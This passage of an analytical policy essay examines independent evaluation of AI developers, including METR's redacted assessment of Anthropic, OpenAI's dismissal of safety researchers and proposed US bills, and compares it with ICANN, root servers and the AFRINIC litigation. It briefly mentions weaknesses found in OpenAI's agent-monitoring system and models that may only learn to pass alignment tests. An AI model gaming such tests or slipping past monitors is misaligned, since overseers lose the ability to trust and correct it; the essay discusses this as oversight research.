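The first major result came on 5 November. METR had spent eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use.

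Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear how far this applies to more complex work.

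Outsiders can't check how METR chose from that wide range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says so at the top and lists what METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second reader would be useful.

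METR says Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from this assessment. That is broader than the categories announced in October, but the study had begun two months earlier. It is unclear whether the narrower terms would have made much more of the evidence public.

Anthropic's reason is partly persuasive. If a research method speeds up AI development, publishing it could help rivals build dangerous systems sooner. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell the two motives apart. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report either. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

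A parliamentary committee does not compete with Anthropic, but sharing the redacted evidence with anyone else increases the risk of a leak. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a second evaluator, such as the UK institute, study the evidence on its premises and publish only whether it agreed with METR.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on a developer's employees, who know which records to ask for and what is missing from the numbers. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. At OpenAI, conversations with METR became part of a dispute over three dismissals.

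OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that all three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

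Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator could still break a rule about what to disclose or how. Without seeing the messages and policies, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or used one as a pretext.

The dismissals could make evaluation harder in either case, because employees who don't know what they may disclose will tell evaluators less. A written list of what employees may share, with protection for anyone who follows it, would help honest employees and make a real breach easier to prove. METR and OpenAI did not publicly break off relations. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

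### How independent METR is

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that METR cannot restrain Anthropic at all because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

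METR's published disagreements are evidence that it provides at least some check. On the same day as its November assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so METR's review may not have influenced the decision.

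Gyges is right about revocable access, and the October terms did not change that. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that standard, apart from the free tokens, but it can't do this work without the company's cooperation.

Even an evaluator with guaranteed access would struggle to verify that a model is safe. Ajeya Cotra works at METR and was one of the Hugging Face investigators, but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because developers do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model that does well on a test of its alignment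 (whether it does what people intend) may only have learned in training to do well on such tests.

Anyone could see from a serial number that Cogent's root server was out of date in 2024, but nobody can check METR's estimate of 80% that way. More evaluators would show how much depends on judgement, if they all saw the evidence and published separately. Cotra's preferred remedy, making the evidence public, would let many more people take part, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

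### Proposals for guaranteed access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give embedded evaluators continuous access. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. METR wants companies to log incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones. According to The Decoder, METR would ideally have independent researchers do this, or at least review the work. These proposals would make outside scrutiny more common, but as long as they are voluntary, a company can change the terms when a finding would hurt it.

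In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president told a subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have done. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and give the government a legal right to block dangerous models.

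- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

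The SAFE AI Act would do most to end evaluators' dependence on permission, because a developer could no longer turn them away. But officials who work inside a company for years may come to share its managers' view of its problems, and some may hope for a job there. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks. In 2013 one such examiner sued the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which had assigned her to Goldman Sachs, alleging that it had fired her for refusing to change a critical finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed the case.

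A government also has its own interests. The Commerce Department promotes American industry, so its evaluators might be lenient with a company the administration considers important in the competition with China. An administration with the power to block models could also use it to punish a developer it disliked, while claiming a technical reason.

A law could reduce both dangers by guaranteeing access to several evaluators and letting each publish its conclusions without approval from the government or the developer. The evaluators would need separate funding and management. METR and the UK institute are not fully separate, because one helps fund the other. Developers should not choose their evaluators, because the most lenient would then get the most work. Sensitive evidence could stay on the developer's premises, with an independent judge deciding disputes over redactions. More people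 would then know each company's secrets, but this is a smaller drawback than letting the company alone decide what the public may learn.

None of the three proposals is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, evaluators would depend largely on developers' consent until mid-2028.

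## Legitimacy, accountability and capture compared across the cases

Nobody can dismiss a root server operator, but an AI developer can turn an evaluator away, and differences like this determine how much of the root's experience applies to AI. The table compares the nine cases on six points. Nobody has measured most of these points, so the entries are judgements based on how each arrangement works. Some of the AI entries concern systems that nobody has built yet.

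| Case | Discretion | Can outsiders check the result? | Can users leave? | Who pays | Who appoints and removes | Countries that could compel those in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postel's control of the root, to 1998 | Much | The file, but not his reasons | Hardly | US research contracts | Nobody formally | One |
| The twelve root server operators | Almost none | Yes | Yes, by keeping a local copy | The operators | Nobody | Four |
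| Custody of the root signing key | Almost none | Mostly, from signatures and recordings | Only by not checking signatures | ICANN | IANA chooses the keyholders | One |
| IANA's root zone work since 2016 | Little | Yes | No | ICANN, from domain fees | ICANN, through its contract with PTI | One |
| Requests to punish a country through the root | Complete | The act, but not whether it was deserved | No | ICANN, from domain fees | ICANN's community appoints the Board | One |
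| The proposed root server council | Considerable | Partly, if someone measures performance | Operators could refuse to join | ICANN at first | Operators and registries | One at first |
| MCP and agent registries | Considerable | The code, but not an agent's conduct | Yes, at a cost | Mostly member companies | For MCP, its lead maintainers | Mostly one |
| Chip verification hardware | Little for location reports, complete for licences | Signed reports, if the chip resists tampering | Only by buying other chips | Undecided | Whoever holds the keys | One under export controls, several under a treaty |
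| Independent evaluators | Much | Seldom | Developers can refuse access | Donors and governments | Developers grant access | Two |

### Discretion and distance from one government

The root server operators have one of the weakest formal arrangements in the table, since nobody appoints, removes or pays them, yet they also have one of the best records. This is probably because their work needs almost no judgement and is easy to check. It matters much more who pays evaluators, who gives them access and who can overrule them, because their work relies heavily on judgement and is hard to check.

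Postel had wide discretion and hardly any formal supervision, which makes him look like a counterexample, but his arrangement did not last long once domain names became valuable.

An organisation can have much more discretion in one job than in another. ICANN has little to decide when it checks a form from Sweden's registry, but if it had agreed to disconnect Russia, it would have had to decide which wars justify disconnection. It limited its discretion by refusing. Designers of chip hardware have a similar choice between location reports and licences.

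The operators are spread over more countries than any other group in the table, but they have the least power. The organisations that write and sign the root zone are all in the United States. An AI service with operators on every continent would look international too, but if a company in one country held the signing keys, the service would still answer to that country's government.

None of this proves that low discretion causes good results. Five of the nine cases involve ICANN, so they are hardly independent of one another.

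### Having a say and getting good results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished "input legitimacy", which comes from people having a say, from "output legitimacy", which comes from good results. He applied the distinction to the European Union, whose institutions solve some problems well but are hard for voters to influence.

The root server operators rely almost entirely on output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Users did not vote for Cogent or NASA, and few would want to as long as names keep resolving. MCP's lead maintainers are in much the same position. But good results earn trust only if people can recognise them. If an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model is safe, the public may not find out for years, so evaluators need procedures that people trust before they can judge the results.

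Both kinds of legitimacy seem to matter in practice. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey experiment in four countries in which procedure and performance each affected people's views of such organisations.

The best evidence on ICANN comes from Jongen and Scholte's *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (2021). In 2018 and 2019 they interviewed 529 people involved in internet governance and asked them to rate their confidence in ICANN from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

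| Group | People interviewed | Share of those invited | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN's staff | 132 | 73% | 3.11 |
| Board members | 30 | 100% | 3.00 |
| Community participants | 305 | 41% | 2.45 |
| Informed outsiders | 62 | 34% | 2.18 |

The informed outsiders were active in internet governance but did not take part in ICANN. The differences between the community's average and each of the others are statistically significant, so confidence seems to fall with distance from the organisation.

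A parallel survey asked 860 leaders in politics, business, the media, research and civil society, most of them in six countries. Half gave no opinion of ICANN. The rest rated their confidence in it at an average of 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 3, which placed it fifth of fourteen global institutions, just ahead of the World Bank. Converted to percentages, the leaders' average is 57% and the informed outsiders' is 55%, so it is not clear that confidence keeps falling outside the internet world. The comparison is rough because the two surveys worded their answer options differently. Jongen and Scholte did not survey the general public because so few people have heard of ICANN.

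People with more influence at ICANN did not have more confidence in it, contrary to what the researchers expected. Government participants, who have a secondary role, gave it 2.58, while the domain industry gave it 2.45. *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (Jongen and Scholte, 2022) also found that participants' views of inequality at ICANN were largely unconnected with how legitimate they thought it was. A further analysis, *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2024), linked participants' confidence to many, but not all, features of ICANN's purpose, procedures and performance.

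These results count against the idea that more influence brings more trust, but only among people who already take part in ICANN. Someone who gave up on it in 2015 would probably not have been in the sample. The interviews also took place before the .org dispute and the overdue accountability reviews.

ICANN's insiders had more confidence in the IETF (3.14) than in ICANN (2.54), and the outsiders also preferred the IETF. Jongen and Scholte observe that confidence was highest in the bodies where governments have no formal role. ICANN's greater discretion could explain the difference between the two just as well, because deciding who gets the .africa domain upsets more people than writing a standard that companies may ignore.

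Lu Heng, whose company is suing Africa's address registry, rejects the idea that taking part confers authority. In CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*, he distinguishes a stakeholder, whom a decision affects, from a principal, who authorises it. ICANN's 85th meeting had 2,195 participants, and the average session had 47 people in the room. He is right that 47 people can't authorise anything on behalf of billions of users. But he would tie binding decisions to network operators, which would give those users even less say and suit a company that controls millions of addresses.

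### Exit, voice, courts and removal

Dissatisfied users can leave, complain, sue or replace the people in charge. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice".

Leaving is the simplest remedy where it is possible, because the party that leaves doesn't have to persuade anyone. Resolvers can do without the root server operators, and the address registries and the IETF can leave ICANN, but owners of domain names are stuck with the one root. With evaluators, the wrong party can leave, because the developer can end an evaluation that the public relies on.

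Objecting is easy but often achieves little. ICANN removed the price limit on .org despite thousands of objections, and ALAC's petitions received no support. Complaints seem to have had more effect when the person complaining could also take other action. California's attorney general, for example, could have taken ICANN to court over .org.

ICANN's Independent Review Process is a weak substitute for a court. Sophia Bekele's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, published on CircleID, lists several cases besides her own. An applicant for .inc, .llc and .llp won its case and $235,000 in fees, but not the domains. The dispute over .persiangulf lasted eleven years and cost more than $274,000 in panel fees. It ended when someone noticed that the company bringing the case had not legally existed since 2018.

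Ordinary courts can force ICANN to disclose its records. Karl Auerbach recalls, in a comment on CircleID's *The Public Interest and the Root*, that he had to sue ICANN to see its accounts while he was one of its directors, and that he won after 18 months. The article, by the law professor Joanna Kulesza, argues that people harmed by ICANN have little recourse beyond internal review, because the root rests on private contracts. It calls for duties modelled on public law, including a tribunal that can order binding remedies.

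John Curran of ARIN, the North American address registry, replied that the Empowered Community is already a binding check on ICANN. He is right about its powers, but they belong to bodies within ICANN, so an injured outsider can't use them unless those bodies take up the case.

Removal is the strongest remedy, but it requires a successor as well as a vote. The threat to replace PTI is fairly credible because its work is already separate from ICANN's. No plan exists for replacing a root server operator. Leaving a provider also requires an alternative, so keeping a second provider ready would probably do more to make a shared AI service accountable than another round of public comments.

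### Capture by operators, customers and the host state

Operators can capture the body meant to supervise them. The proposed root server council carries that risk because operators would hold half the votes, and MCP carries it because of the powers its lead maintainers have.

Customers can capture a body by paying for it. Auerbach writes that people in his circles think ICANN has been captured by the companies it regulates, which also fund it. ICANN's rejection of the sale of .org is some evidence against that. Evaluators face a similar danger even if they take no money from AI developers, because they depend on them for access.

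The host state can exert pressure through its courts, contracts and sanctions. The US government pressured Postel in 1998 and could still pressure ICANN and Verisign.

A remedy for one kind of capture can make another more likely. Taking votes from operators means giving them to customers or governments. Moving ICANN out of American jurisdiction would protect it from a hostile president, but the California official who can investigate it on the public's behalf would lose that power.

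### AFRINIC and capture by litigation

A single member can also paralyse an institution by suing it. AFRINIC, based in Mauritius, allocates internet addresses in Africa and the Indian Ocean and records who holds them. Emmanuel Vitus reports in CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry* that from 2013 AFRINIC gave 6,291,456 addresses to Cloud Innovation, Lu Heng's company in the Seychelles. These were IPv4 addresses, an older format scarce enough that brokers lease them to networks.

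In 2021 AFRINIC accused Cloud Innovation of breaking its agreement and tried to take back the company's addresses. Measurements in CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* link Cloud Innovation to 81% of the AFRINIC IPv4 addresses found in use outside Africa. Whether that use breached the agreement depends on the agreement's terms.

Cloud Innovation obtained one court order that stopped AFRINIC from recovering the addresses and another that froze AFRINIC's bank account. *AFRINIC crisis meeting presentation* (2025), from ISPA, the South African internet providers' association, reports that lawsuits then blocked board elections and that a court ruled the board had too few directors left to decide anything, including who should be chief executive. AFRINIC went into receivership in September 2023.

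The receiver, a court-appointed administrator, held an election in June 2025. One party claimed powers of attorney from nearly half the members. At least one member arrived to vote and found someone else already voting on its behalf, according to ISPA's *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025). The receiver annulled the election. In July, Cloud Innovation asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC. The prime minister of Mauritius then ordered an investigation, which protects AFRINIC from dissolution while the investigation is under way.

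Members elected a new board in September 2025, and AFRINIC planned a policy meeting in Cape Town for 18 November 2026, according to AFRINIC (2026). But the petition to dissolve AFRINIC is still pending. A Mauritian judge told Vitus that the court would probably hear it in February 2027, although no published order confirms the date.

Lu Heng says all this is accountability at work. In CircleID's *AFRINIC, Member Rights and Executive Interference*, he points out that the court appointed the receiver at his company's request, and that the receivership led to the election of the present board. In June 2025 the court also ordered AFRINIC to list the company as a member. Nkosi (2026) reports in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* that AFRINIC relies on a later oral ruling that called the company "simply a resource member". The receiver has demanded that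 the registrar of companies delete the entry.

A company that believes a registry is wrongly taking its addresses should be able to sue, and the courts sided with Cloud Innovation several times. But the dispute harmed every other member. AFRINIC puts its legal costs in the millions of dollars, and for years its members had no working board. "Paralysis" describes this better than "capture", though the petition seeks a liquidator of Cloud Innovation's choice, which goes beyond paralysis.

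AFRINIC's paralysis also gave others a chance to gain influence. The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN Fosters Some Not So Smart Ideas for AFRINIC* (2025) describes how Smart Africa, which grew out of a summit of African heads of state, presented itself as the organisation to lead reform and signed a memorandum with ICANN. AFRINIC now also depends on a prime minister's decision for protection from dissolution.

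Kulesza thinks the AFRINIC case shows how fragile institutions are when they rest on procedural norms instead of legal guarantees. Curran instead blames the courts for disrupting a system that otherwise runs smoothly on consensus. But the courts could do this much damage only because AFRINIC had no way to function once it lost its quorum, so Curran's explanation is incomplete.

The root servers are harder to paralyse in this way. The twelve operators have no joint company, bank account or contract, so a lawsuit against one leaves the other eleven running. They also don't hand out anything that could be leased. The proposed council would weaken this protection somewhat, since it could have money and the power to remove operators.

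An agent registry or a chip licensing authority would be much more like AFRINIC, because one legal entity would control something valuable. It would need rules for when its board lacks a quorum, money to operate while its accounts are frozen, and a successor that could take over its records.

### Is ICANN a model for AI?

The case for ICANN as a model draws on Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. She found that several overlapping centres of authority, an arrangement called polycentric governance, can work better than one. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, presents ICANN as a successful example of this and as support for applying Ostrom's principles to AI. He writes that ICANN has defined constituencies, lets affected parties help make the rules, holds regular independent reviews, and has sanctions up to removal of the board. He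 also argues that spreading vetoes among many bodies makes capture harder.

Harré describes ICANN's rules more accurately than its practice. When he published in August 2025, ICANN's accountability review was about two years overdue, and the Empowered Community had not used even its milder powers against the delay. Spreading veto power across several parties makes an institution harder to correct as well as harder to capture.

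The root is also an unusual example of a commons, because reading the root zone does not deplete it the way fishing can deplete a fishery. IPv4 addresses are much more like a fishery, because they are scarce and one holder's gain is another's loss. One of the five registries that manage them came close to collapse.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies Ostrom's idea to AI's computing power and models. Its examples include Europe's shared supercomputers and BigScience, a collaboration that released an openly licensed language model. These projects give more people access to AI, which is easier than restraining anyone. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that a "network of networks" would survive the failure of any one part, as computer networks do. But regulators with different rules can't replace one another the way root servers can, because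 root servers all do the same thing.

Other writers reject the analogy. In CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Chris McElroy notes that ICANN manages a root that must be unique, whereas "AI has no root". He asks whether this makes AI easier or harder to govern. Mark Datysgeld replies in the comments that the single root made capture of the DNS feasible. He adds that anyone can copy an open AI model, retrain it and ignore whoever tries to control it. He would look for chokepoints, such as the supply of computing power, but doubts they will become unavoidable.

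Charles Mok of Stanford University adds that people wanted one internet, but nobody sensible wants only one AI. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, he writes that most governments and users want more competition and choice. Engineers also built the internet's early institutions, whereas big companies and governments controlled AI from the start. Mok would keep only the general idea of sharing power from the bottom up. Bekele attacked him for holding up ICANN as a model, but Mok denied doing so. Both agree that ICANN's narrow technical mandate does not suit a technology that affects jobs, elections and war.

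These objections are convincing against an ICANN for AI as a whole. They are weaker against shared infrastructure, because some AI services would have a root. If every chip needed a licence signed with one set of keys, those keys would be a chokepoint in the computing supply that Datysgeld has in mind. A list of trusted agent registries could become another. Copying a model would not avoid either chokepoint, because the copy would still need a chip to run on and other agents may refuse to deal with it. The objection that "AI has no root" is therefore a good reason not to create one where none is needed.

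### One institution or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of treaties and international organisations to assess whether AI should have a central authority. A central body has more political power and spares poorer countries the cost of attending many forums, but it is slow to create. In trade talks, for example, 19 countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%.

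They argue that a single institution gives lobbyists one target, but that dividing power among many institutions favours whoever can afford to send people to all of them. ICANN's critics usually mention only the first risk, but Verisign's several roles at the root are the kind of advantage that large organisations have when power is divided.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that design details matter most, and that locking in a poor central institution could be worse than fragmentation. An ineffective body can block better ones just by existing. The proposed root server council could do this if it stayed in its preparatory phases for years.

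They place each policy area as a whole at one point on a scale of centralisation. The root has a single list but many publishers, which suggests that different parts of one service can be centralised to different degrees. This leaves open who controls the central part, where most of the power lies.

### Can voluntary norms restrain powerful companies?

The root server operators have kept to their main norms for decades without a contract. But breaking those norms would gain them almost nothing, and others would soon notice. They have been less consistent when a norm required extra work.

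Harré gives a better example of norms that hold even when people could gain by breaking them. Lobster fishers in Maine divide the coast into informal territories, and those from each harbour defend their own. They first warn an intruder, then interfere with the intruder's traps, and eventually destroy the gear. Nobody designed this system, but the fishers can see a breach and punish it. Root server operators can only embarrass a colleague at a meeting, and METR can only publish criticism of a developer, which may then stop cooperating.

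AI developers have far more to gain from breaking a norm than root server operators do. Stricter rules don't solve this because they attract fewer participants, which Cihon and colleagues describe as a trade-off between breadth and depth. The companies and states with the most to lose are likely to stay out, and they are often the ones that most need restraint.

Voluntary norms are therefore probably enough for a naming registry, where nearly everyone wants the same result. But limiting training, or examining a developer that has something to hide, requires someone who can penalize refusal.

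Cloud companies could enforce independent evaluation without a government by refusing to host models that haven't been through it, much as browser makers pressured websites to adopt encryption. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models as well as cloud services, so they would be enforcing the rule partly against themselves.
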